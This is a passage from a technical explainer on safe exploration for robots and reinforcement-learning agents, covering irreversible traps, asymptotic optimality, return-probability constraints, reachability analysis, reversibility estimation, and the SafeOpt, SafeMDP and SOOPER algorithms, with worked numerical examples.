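The algorithm learns slowly. With a single input number, the main factor in the learning term is $T^{2/3}$, but the logarithms are large enough that, with all constants set to 1, the term drops below $T$ only after more than ten million rounds. With ten input numbers, the main factor is $T^{11/12}$, which is barely sublinear, and a camera image has many thousands of numbers. A robot could use this method only if somebody had already reduced its situation to a few quantities that determine the danger.

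In simulations with a single input number, the cautious algorithm performed much better than the bound suggests. Liaw and Plaut ran four scenarios of up to 500,000 rounds. Inputs came from either a Gaussian distribution, where extreme values are rare, or a Cauchy distribution, where they are fairly common. Committing gave a reward of either always 1 or $1 - |x|$. A standard algorithm that ignores unfamiliarity did well in three scenarios but extremely badly in the fourth, where extreme inputs were common and committing on them gave large negative rewards. The cautious algorithm did well in all four. The reward functions satisfied the smoothness assumption exactly, and the right $L$ was supplied, so these tests don't show what happens when the assumption is false.

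On a real robot, a small change in input can often cause a large change in outcome. For example, moving a wheel two centimetres can take it over the edge of a stair. A sudden drop like this has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and a very steep one has a constant so large that it permits almost no exploration. Liaw and Plaut list non-smooth rewards and unknown values of $L$ among the limitations of their work.

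### Agents that eventually try everything

Since sublinear regret is out of reach where traps exist, some theorists have asked for less. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it then is. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the best expected discounted reward available in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be what the agent's policy will achieve. The strong form of the definition requires that

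$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

in every environment that a computer program could describe. The agent doesn't have to make up for earlier mistakes, only to stop making new ones.

Cohen and colleagues proved that even this modest requirement is dangerous. If an agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some time on, the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent either destroys itself or ends up unable to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second case incapacitated, because a capable machine in the real world could normally destroy itself.

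The result needs one assumption, called No Heaven, that no sequence of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The proof has two parts.

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment must carry out every plan infinitely often if it keeps getting the chance, even a plan such as walking off a balcony. Suppose that it carries out some plan only finitely many times. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one except that the next attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it observes the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the imagined environment, it keeps passing up the maximum value of 1 for something less. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

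If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the probability of surviving $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which approaches zero as $N$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts.

Nearly the same result holds under a weaker definition, which only requires the agent to be optimal on average over time. The theorem also covers agents that choose their experiments by how much they expect to learn, instead of exploring at random.

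The theorem gives no time limit, so a household robot might be scrapped after ten years, long before it tried walking off a balcony. Its designers can also exclude most of the imagined environments, because they know that walking off a balcony doesn't bring endless reward. But the agent in the theorem excludes nothing in advance, and a designer who tells it to ignore some possibilities has given it prior knowledge. In practice, a robot should not have to disprove every remote possibility of a benefit by experiment.

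### Whether asymptotic optimality is the right standard

The obvious objection to wanting an asymptotically optimal robot is that once it has fallen down the stairs, all its actions are equally useless, so whatever it does there counts as optimal. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) made this point about their own result in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, which proves a form of asymptotic optimality for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that repeatedly draws one hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. They warned that this standard gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and that an agent meeting it has to explore all the traps in case they contain "hidden treasure".

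Hutter had defended a similar standard in 2000. He counted a wrong first choice in Heaven or Hell as one error rather than the loss of $T$ rewards. He thought this fairer because nobody deserves much blame for a single wrong decision made with too little information. His standard is reasonable for comparing the competence of learning algorithms, but poor for deciding whether a robot may work in someone's home, where the harm from a fall doesn't depend on whether the robot was to blame. Plaut and colleagues object that such a standard counts an agent that has entered hell as a success.

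Cohen and colleagues treat their theorem as a reason to give up asymptotic optimality. One alternative is a Bayes-optimal agent, which starts with a *prior* (an assignment of probabilities to possible environments) and maximises its expected reward under those probabilities. It can stop exploring when it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives no reward until some unknown time and a reward of 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the reward never starting. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will never give one rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, less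 than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent stops exploring.

A Bayes-optimal agent can be sensibly cautious only if its prior is sensible. Leike and colleagues note that a sufficiently bad prior can make such an agent follow almost any bad policy, as long as the policy yields some reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment with two options, one of which gives a high reward but can be a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior badly understated the danger kept choosing that option and had high rates of catastrophe. The experiment also tested an infra-Bayesian agent, which considers a range of probabilities and plans for the worst of them instead of relying on a single prior. In a relatively safe setting, its caution led to substantially higher regret than that of the ordinary Bayesian agents.

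Even an accurate prior doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose worlds A and B of Heaven or Hell each have a probability of 1/2. Averaged over the prior, every policy has a regret of $T/2$. If world A has a probability of 99%, the best policy is to choose 0, and its average regret is still $T/100$, which is linear in $T$. Kosoy's argument about traps thus extends to Bayesian agents. A prior that contains traps is in general *unlearnable*, meaning no policy reduces the average regret per step to zero as the run gets longer. There are exceptions, for instance when a harmless test reveals which door is which. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes how agents should act where there may be traps as a big open question.

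A Bayes-optimal robot would go through the door that it calculates is 99% likely to be safe, accepting a 1% risk of destruction. That may be the best available decision, but the people who would bear the risk should decide whether it is acceptable. The 99% figure comes from a prior, which is an assumption the robot can't check without going through the door.

### The assumptions that restore guarantees

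The most common assumption is that every error is recoverable. Leike and colleagues state this as a condition on the environment, under which an agent that follows the worst possible policy for a while and then switches to the best one must lose almost nothing compared with an agent that followed the best policy from the start, provided that the switch comes late enough. Under this condition and some mild conditions on discounting, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret. Laboratory resets have a similar effect. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in environments without traps tend to enter every trap they encounter if the environment does contain them.

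Another approach relies on a fallback policy known to be safe by some margin. Liaw and Plaut describe a body of work that combines this with a limit on how bad any single step can be. Suppose the permitted average cost is 0.10 per step, the fallback costs 0.04, and no action can cost more than 1. If the robot explores with probability $q$ and otherwise uses the fallback, its expected cost is at most $0.04(1-q) + q$. This stays within the limit as long as $q$ is no more than 1/16, so the robot can try any action on an average of one step in sixteen. The calculation works for harms like scratched furniture, where costs add up and have a ceiling, but it offers little reassurance if an exploratory step could kill someone.

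An operator can also supply knowledge directly, by specifying forbidden actions or providing a mentor. Kosoy favours a mentor when human knowledge is too complex or intuitive to write down, and proves a regret bound for an agent that can hand decisions to a mentor.

Abort conditions need assumptions of this kind too. In Heaven or Hell the damage is complete after a single step, so a test that runs during the action can't prevent it. Stopping early helps only if the action begins harmlessly and gives a detectable warning in time to respond. To rely on an abort condition, the operator needs some reason to believe that an untried action will do both.

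| Assumption | What it buys | How it fails on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are recoverable | Ordinary trial and error achieves sublinear regret, because later good results make up for any mistake. | A fall can destroy the robot or injure someone, and a home has no reset. |
| The safety constraint is known in advance | The robot can rule out forbidden actions without trying them. | Designers have to foresee each hazard and describe it in terms the sensors can detect. A rule against touching power strips doesn't cover water that runs into one from across the room. |
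| Outcomes are smooth | Results in one situation limit how bad a similar situation can be, so the robot can work outwards from what it knows. | Outcomes change abruptly at edges and when objects make or lose contact. Nobody may know $L$, and two camera images can be nearly identical when the dangers are not. |
| A safe fallback is always available | The robot can decline any unfamiliar action at a known, limited cost. | A humanoid in mid-step or a robot holding a pan of hot oil can't simply stop. A robot that always declines also learns nothing about the action. |
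| A mentor is available | The robot can learn about dangerous actions without trying them. | The person may be absent or too slow. Cohen and colleagues add that people may fail to recognise the danger in a complex, unfamiliar sequence of actions, even if they would never carry it out themselves. |

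## Working out which states the robot can return from

An operator who accepts some of these assumptions still has to decide which states are off limits. Nobody can prove that a state is unrecoverable by trying every sequence of actions, so researchers instead use quantities that a computer can calculate or estimate, such as the probability that the robot could get home.

### Requiring a way back

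People learning to fly a model helicopter stay low at first, so that they can shut it down at any moment and it will still land safely. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) applies the same idea to robots. A robot may follow an exploration policy only if it could probably return home whenever someone recalled it.

The robot has a belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the transition probabilities $P$. It leaves its home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At the recall time $T$ it is in some state $S_T$ and switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. Let $B_{s_0}$ be 1 if the robot then reaches home and 0 if it never does. The exploration policy is *$\delta$-safe* if there is a return policy for which

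$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}^P_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}^P_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

The innermost term is the probability that the robot gets home from $S_T$. The formula averages this probability over the states the robot might be in when it is recalled, and then over the possible versions of $P$. The operator chooses the threshold $\delta$.

The robot has to use the same return policy for every version of $P$. If one of the two doors in Heaven or Hell leads home, a route certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

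Averaging the versions of $P$ and planning with the result would also be a mistake. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that it can always climb a certain ramp and a 50% chance that it never can. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying always gets up eventually, when its real chance of getting up is only 50%.

Safety can depend on how often the robot visits a state, so a list of forbidden states isn't enough either. If each crossing of a wet floor carries a 2% risk of a ruinous fall, the probability of returning is 96% for a policy that crosses twice and 94% for one that crosses three times.

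### A door and a window

Suppose the threshold for the return probability is 0.95 and the robot is at a door that will close behind it. The robot believes with probability 0.90 that the door opens from the far side, and there is no other way back. Its return probability would be 0.90, so it is not allowed to go through.

There is a window beside the door, and the robot can look through it for a handle on the far side. Suppose it would see a handle on 90% of doors that open from that side and on 25% of doors that don't. If it does see one, its belief that the door opens rises to

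$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.90}{0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.81}{0.835} \approx 0.97,$$

and it may go through.

The robot may now go through the door because it has new information, which it gained without risk because looking leaves it on the near side whatever it sees. If it had seen no handle, its belief would have fallen to about 0.55 and the door would have stayed off limits. Looking separates the doors the robot may use from those it may not, but it doesn't make doors safer on average, since the belief averaged over both results is still 0.90.

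The window helps only because handles are more common on doors that open. Moldovan and Abbeel allow for such correlations in the robot's belief, and they consider it critical for safety that a robot can learn about an action before trying it. The doors in Heaven or Hell are identical, so the robot has no such clue there. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's simulations, an explorer on a grid of squares with unknown heights first rules out a move because it knows of no return path, but allows it after seeing more of the map.

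### Making the calculation feasible

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. Their proof encodes 3SAT in the robot's route home. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. To get home, the robot has to cross one stage for each clause. Each stage has three passages, one for each term in the clause, and a passage is open only if its term is true. The robot considers all assignments equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. A fast method for finding safe policies would therefore also solve 3SAT fast, and no known method solves 3SAT in polynomial time.

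Their approximation plans with the average transition probabilities, $\bar P$, but subtracts a penalty wherever the possible versions of $P$ disagree. The correction for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

which is zero if the robot is certain of the transition probabilities and negative otherwise. With this correction, the calculation gives a lower bound on the return probability. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the best bound from every state. It then finds the exploration policy with the highest exploration reward among those whose bound is at least $\delta$. Computers can solve both problems efficiently.

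The disadvantage is excessive caution. For a door that either always opens or never does, the bound is $2p - 1$, ignoring discounting, where $p$ is the believed probability that it opens. This effectively doubles every risk. At $p = 0.97$ the bound is 0.94, so the approximate algorithm would keep the robot out even after it had looked through the window. It would let the robot in only if $p$ were at least 0.975.

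Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. Their simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. They measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required return probability | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
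| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the others, those with looser thresholds learned more, and a threshold of 1.0 made exploration impossible. A rover that planned with the averaged model and no penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at a threshold of 0.98. These scores measure how much each rover learned, not how often it would get trapped, so they don't show which threshold to choose.

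*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), which describes another simulation on Martian terrain, concludes that an explorer has to check both that it can return and that its moves are safe.

The guarantee is weaker on long journeys, because the algorithm treats the robot's current state as home each time it replans. Suppose a robot goes through ten doors in a row, each with an independent 96% chance of opening from the far side. Every door passes a threshold of 0.95, but the robot has only a 66% chance of getting back to its charging station. An operator who wants the robot to be able to return to the station has to keep the station as the home state throughout.

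### Working backwards from failure

On a grid of 5,000 squares, Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm took about six seconds to plan each step at a threshold of 0.98. A stumbling humanoid has much less time. Control engineers can do most of the computation beforehand with *reachability analysis*, which calculates the dangerous states from a model of the dynamics. As *Infusing Reachability-Based Safety into Planning and Control for Multi-agent Interactions* (2020) explains, the robot then only has to look up the results in a table.

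Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, describe the standard method. An engineer specifies the *failure set*, which contains the states where the failure has already happened, and a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative inside this set. A typical margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value function $V$ then satisfies

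$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from $s$ onwards if it acts as well as possible. If it is negative, the robot is doomed to fail whatever it does.

The computer starts with $V = \ell$ and applies the equation repeatedly. The first pass marks the states from which every action leads straight into the failure set. Each later pass marks the states from which every action leads into a marked state, until nothing changes. The unmarked states form the *viable set*, the largest set of states from which some control keeps the system safe forever.

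A viable robot can avoid failure forever, but it can't necessarily get home. For example, a robot locked in a pantry may never fail, but it can't return to work. *VBOC* (2023) argues that for most robot arms, a state is viable exactly when the arm can come to rest from it.

A car approaching a wall shows that failure can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the car can't steer and can brake at up to 8 m/s². From a speed of $v$ metres per second, it needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop. Working backwards from the wall gives a highest viable speed of 4 m/s at 1 metre, 8 m/s at 4 metres and 12 m/s at 9 metres. A car travelling at 12 m/s can still stop when it is 10 metres away. If it doesn't brake, then a tenth of a second later it is 8.8 metres away and will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A contact sensor would not yet detect a problem. Braking is still worthwhile, because it reduces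 the impact speed to about 1.8 m/s.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that inserts objects into the path of a car, contains many cases like this. At the shortest warning time, half a second, constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented a collision in 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in the other. By the formula above, a car with half a second of warning can stop before hitting a stationary object only if it is travelling at 8 m/s or less.

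Nakamura and colleagues found a similar delay in a simulated manipulation task, where an arm knocked over two blocks while reaching for a third. A classifier that recognises fallen blocks detected the failure at step 28, but the value function had identified the state as unrecoverable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. An abort condition that waits for a fallen block would therefore trigger 14 steps too late. For this reason, some abort conditions use a learned estimate of whether the robot can still recover.

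Exact reachability analysis works only with a correct model and a small number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the table for a car with two position coordinates and a heading has a million entries. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its table would have $10^{28}$ entries. For such systems, researchers approximate $V$ with a neural network.

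Nakamura and colleagues trained an approximation of this kind inside a world model that had learned from camera images. They checked it on a simulated car with a fixed speed, for which they could calculate the exact answer. The approximation wrongly classified only 0.3% of states as safe. Its avoidance policy kept the car safe in 240 of 250 runs, each from a starting state where the exact controller would have succeeded. But the training data, 2,000 trajectories of random driving, covered this small environment thoroughly.

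### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Without a model of the physics, a robot can still estimate which actions it can undo. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) define the reversibility of an action as the highest probability, under any policy, of returning to the state in which the robot took it. This probability is hard to calculate, so they trained a neural network on a simpler task. The network receives two observations from the same trajectory in random order and predicts which came first.

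Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, uses falling objects to explain how the order of events can indicate whether a change is reversible. A glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the change is probably irreversible. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either position can come first.

For an action $a$ in state $s$, let $\bar\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that $s$ comes after the state that $a$ produced, in trajectories containing both. Let $\phi_\pi(s,a)$ be the true probability of returning to $s$ under the current policy $\pi$. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

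$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\,\phi_\pi(s,a).$$

If the score $\bar\phi_\pi$ is 0.05, for example, the probability of returning is at most 0.10. A low score therefore identifies an action that the robot is unlikely to undo, but a high score doesn't show that an action is reversible.

A low score can also result from how the robot behaved while collecting data. If it always walks from the kitchen to the hall and never back, going through the doorway looks as irreversible in its data as breaking a glass. In theory, randomness in the policy helps, because if every action has at least probability $\rho$ in every state, an action that the robot can reverse in $K$ steps has a score of at least $\rho^K/2$. But in Ferret's example from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, undoing one push takes 17 actions. With $\rho = 0.1$, the guaranteed minimum score would be $5 \times 10^{-18}$,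 which no network could distinguish from zero.

Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate both as a penalty on the reward and as a filter that rejects actions with low scores. They tested the filter on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. With the filter, a policy that picked moves at random kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. Ferret writes that the filter can guarantee safe interactions "from the very first step". However, the estimator had already learned from random trajectories that failed after only 20 steps on average, in a simulator where failures did no harm.

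The penalty is better suited to tasks that require some irreversible actions. A household robot that refused every irreversible action couldn't crack an egg. Ferret estimates that about half of Sokoban levels require irreversible actions, and an agent with the penalty still learned to solve nearly all of the 1,000 test levels. With only a penalty, though, a large enough reward could outweigh the risk of a fall down the stairs. Neither version distinguishes acceptable irreversible changes, such as a broken egg, from unacceptable ones, such as a broken robot, so the operator has to specify which are acceptable.

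Human labels can provide more direct evidence of which states are irreversible. *When to Ask for Help* reduces the number of labels needed by relying on the fact that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state in a recording by checking the middle, then the middle of the half that contains it, and so on. This takes about 17 checks for 100,000 steps. On object-manipulation tasks, the resulting system needed about 100 human interventions in 3 million steps of training. It still had to enter irreversible states during exploration to learn where they were.

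### Undoing a fall in a simulator

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combines a reversibility estimate with an undo operation. For each state $s$ and action $a$, a table stores an estimate $\Phi(s,a)$ of the probability of returning to $s$ within $K$ steps. After each trial, the estimate moves slightly towards 1 if the agent returned in time and towards 0 if it didn't. The agent loses reward in proportion to $1 - \Phi(s,a)$. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the algorithm performs a *rollback*, which puts the agent back in its previous state.

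One test used a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent that fell lost 100 points and went back to the start. Sorstkins and colleagues ran each version for 100,000 episodes.

| Version | Falls per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 2.209 | −399.8 |
| Reversibility penalty only | 2.378 | −427.5 |
| Rollback only | 0.004 | −174.9 |
| Full method | 0.004 | −179.8 |

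The rollback accounted for all of the improvement, and the reversibility penalty alone made the results slightly worse. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to frequent resets and to moves that leave the agent where it was. With $K = 2$, an agent walking steadily towards the goal never returns to its earlier squares in time, so it receives a penalty for making progress. But a fall from the starting square puts the agent back where it was, which can make the fall look reversible.

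The low number of falls is also a misleading measure of safety. The algorithm decides whether to roll back only after observing the reward and the next state. By then the agent has stepped off the cliff, and the simulator restores its earlier position. A physical robot that has fallen down a staircase has no saved state to restore. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback needs access to a safe previous state, which is realistic in simulated grids but can be difficult to provide in real systems. The result supports letting a robot practise in a simulator, but not using rollback as a safeguard in a home.

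### Estimates for states the robot has never visited

All these learned estimates are least reliable where the robot has no experience. In the table used by Sorstkins and colleagues, an untried action keeps the value the designer gave it at the start, so its estimate is only the designer's assumption about the environment. The best initial value was 0 or 0.1 on the cliff grid, but 0.8 to 0.9 in a taxi simulation where most moves are harmless. The score used by Grinsztajn and colleagues is undefined for two states that never occur in the same trajectory, although the neural network will still produce a number for them.

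The resulting errors can be cautious or dangerous. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on a car that only drove straight or turned left, the system classified states as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a dangerous error. The world model had no data on a car entering one of two failure regions, and when predicting what would happen there, it showed the car jumping to a safe position outside. A value function trained on such predictions will classify states as safe even when failure is unavoidable.

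Seo and colleagues therefore add unfamiliar states to the failure set. They treat a transition as a failure if several models' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of attempts without a safety filter and in 30% with a filter that didn't account for unfamiliarity. Counting unfamiliar states as failures reduced this to 20%. But the filter then overrode 38% of actions, up from 7%, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%.

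The threshold's statistical guarantee limits how often the system mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses a danger. Predictors trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

Treating everything unfamiliar as a failure is reasonable once a robot has finished learning, but while it is still exploring, this rules out the actions that would provide new data. The robot can then make progress only if it can learn about an action from a safe position, as with the window, or is allowed to try actions just beyond what it knows.

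## Choosing which unknown actions to try

To choose among actions slightly beyond what a robot knows, most methods with safety guarantees use a version of the same rule. The robot rejects any action that would be unsafe under even one model of the world that still fits its data. From the remaining actions, it takes the one that should teach it the most.

The result rules out some of the models, so the robot can next try actions that looked dangerous only because of those models. This process is called *safe-set expansion*, where the safe set is the set of states and actions currently known to be safe.

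### Pressing a part without breaking it

Suppose a robot has to press a plastic part into place, and the part may break if its strain exceeds 10 on some scale. The robot has already pressed with a force of 2 newtons and measured a strain of 4. Its operator assumes that strain never falls as the force increases, and that it rises by at most 2 per newton. The limit of 2 per newton is a smoothness assumption. If the robot has measured strain $s$ at force $F$, it can safely press with any force up to

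$$F + \frac{10 - s}{2}.$$

1. A strain of 4 at 2 N leaves a margin of 6. At 2 per newton, it takes another 3 N to use this up, so the robot may press with up to 5 N.
2. At 5 N the strain could be anything from 4 to 10. This range is wider than at any smaller force, so the robot learns most by trying 5 N. It measures a strain of 7, which permits up to 6.5 N.
3. At 6.5 N it measures a strain of 8, which permits up to 7.5 N.

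The robot makes progress because each strain it measures is lower than the worst case. If it had measured a strain of 10 at 5 N, it would have had to stop there.

The robot increases its force by smaller amounts as it nears the limit. If the strain rose by 1 per newton from the first measurement on, it would reach 10 at 8 N. Each press would then cover half the remaining gap to 8 N, giving forces of 5, 6.5, 7.25 and 7.625 N. Sensor error would make the robot stop earlier. If it could measure each strain only to within 0.5, it would have to assume the higher value and would never press harder than 7.5 N.

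Now suppose the part buckles at 6 N. Below that force it behaves as before, so the robot gets the same readings at 2 and 5 N. The rule again permits 6.5 N, and the robot breaks the part. The calculation was correct, but the strain jumped at 6 N, so the assumption that it changes by at most 2 per newton was false and the guarantee didn't apply.

The robot could not have discovered the mistake from its data, because the strain had risen by only 1 per newton between its two readings, which made the assumed limit of 2 look cautious. Smaller steps would help only if the part gave some warning before it buckled. Preferring informative actions also adds to the danger, because it tends to take the robot to the edge of the permitted range, where it depends most on the assumed limit.

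### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this procedure into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It searches for the best decision, such as the best settings for a robot's controller, while trying only decisions whose value $f(x)$ is at least a threshold $h$. In the strain example, $f$ would be the margin left before the part breaks, and $h$ would be zero.

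SafeOpt represents the unknown function with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions. For each decision $x$, the process gives an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, which is small near past measurements and larger further away. From these the algorithm calculates a confidence interval,

$$\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\beta_t$ controls how cautious the interval is. SafeOpt also keeps the tightest limits found so far, so the interval for a decision never widens. Let $\ell_t(x)$ be its lower end and $u_t(x)$ its upper end. A new decision $x'$ joins the safe set if some decision $x$ already in the set satisfies

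$$\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two decisions and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. This is the strain calculation with an allowance for measurement error.

SafeOpt then chooses between two kinds of decision within the safe set. A decision is an *expander* if a measurement at the optimistic end of its interval, $u_t(x)$, would add at least one new decision to the safe set. It is a *potential maximiser* if it could still be the best safe decision. SafeOpt tries whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest interval, and ignores other decisions even if they are more uncertain.

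Expanders are necessary because reaching a good decision may require trying poor ones first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always picks the safe decision with the highest optimistic value. On some test functions, the simpler method neglected low-value decisions at the edge of the safe set and got stuck at a local optimum.

SafeOpt's main theorem assumes at least one decision known to be safe, a known $L$, and a known limit on how complicated $f$ can be. With probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt then tries only safe decisions and, after a finite number of trials, finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the region it can safely reach. This region contains the decisions reached by repeatedly expanding the starting set, with $f$ known to accuracy $\varepsilon$. No algorithm with the same information can show that a decision outside this region is safe,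 so none can guarantee finding the best decision overall.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on functions drawn from a Gaussian process, which satisfied the algorithm's assumptions, and it very rarely tried an unsafe decision. They also tested it on data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where poor electrode settings are often painful. A standard algorithm without a safety rule soon chose a setting below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable settings first.

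An operator who doesn't know $L$ can drop the Lipschitz test and rely on the confidence intervals alone. This still requires an assumption about smoothness, because the Gaussian process needs a *kernel*, a formula for how strongly a result at one point predicts the result at another. If the kernel makes this relationship too strong, the intervals will be too narrow.

### Adding a route there and back

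SafeOpt can try any safe decision at any time, but a robot in the kitchen can't immediately try an action in the cellar. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore also requires that the robot can reach a new state from the safe set and return through states it can already classify as safe. Among the states that meet all the requirements and could expand the safe set, the robot travels to the most uncertain one by the shortest safe path.

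SafeMDP assumes that the robot knows where each move would take it, but not which moves are safe. Its main theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the robot explores everything it can safely reach without making an unsafe move. The SafeMDP paper acknowledges that such a guarantee is impossible without prior knowledge, for instance if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next.

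They simulated a rover on a 120-by-70-metre piece of Martian terrain with a crater that it could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees for extra safety. It explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. Versions with parts of the rule removed did worse:

- Without the return requirement, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
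- Without the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
- Without the focus on expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

The successful version was less cautious than the theorem requires. The proofs for both SafeOpt and SafeMDP set

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,I_t \log^3(t/\delta),$$

where $B$ limits the complexity of the function and $I_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could provide about it. For a permitted failure probability of 5%, the factor multiplying $I_t$ is already about 8,000 at the first measurement. In the Mars simulation, the researchers fixed $\beta_t$ at 2. They explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the rover conservative, since each step beyond the known region uses up some of the permitted failure probability. The simulation is therefore evidence that the selection rule is useful,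 but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

### SOOPER, step by step

SafeOpt and SafeMDP work for a modest number of settings or grid squares. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method for continuous movement. SOOPER starts from an existing cautious policy, called the *prior policy*, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. This policy is safe but performs poorly, for example because it takes a long detour around every obstacle.

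As in the constrained problems described earlier, the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a budget $d$. SOOPER then works as follows:

1. **Collect the plausible models.** From all the data so far, the robot learns a prediction $\mu_n(s,a)$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. A model is plausible if its predictions stay within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of $\mu_n$ everywhere, and it must also have passed this test in every earlier episode.
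2. **Estimate the cost of switching to the prior policy.** Ideally, the robot would calculate this cost under the worst plausible model. Since that takes too much computation, SOOPER uses the central prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step. The result, $Q_n(s,a)$, is a high estimate of the cost of taking action $a$ now and following the prior policy afterwards.
3. **Check each action.** Let $c_{<t}$ be the discounted cost so far in the episode. The robot takes the exploratory action $a_t$ only if

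$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

4. **Otherwise, use the prior policy.** The robot repeats the check at every step.
5. **Plan the next episode in the learned model.** The robot updates its model with the new data and practises in simulation. A simulated episode ends wherever the real robot would have switched, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the prior policy would have earned from there. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

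Suppose the robot is allowed 5 collisions with furniture per session and has had 3. Ignoring discounting, it predicts 1.2 more collisions on average if it takes a shortcut past a table and then follows the prior policy. Adding an uncertainty penalty of 0.5 brings the total to 4.7, so it may take the shortcut. If the area is less familiar and the penalty is 1.5, the total is 5.7 and it has to use the prior policy.

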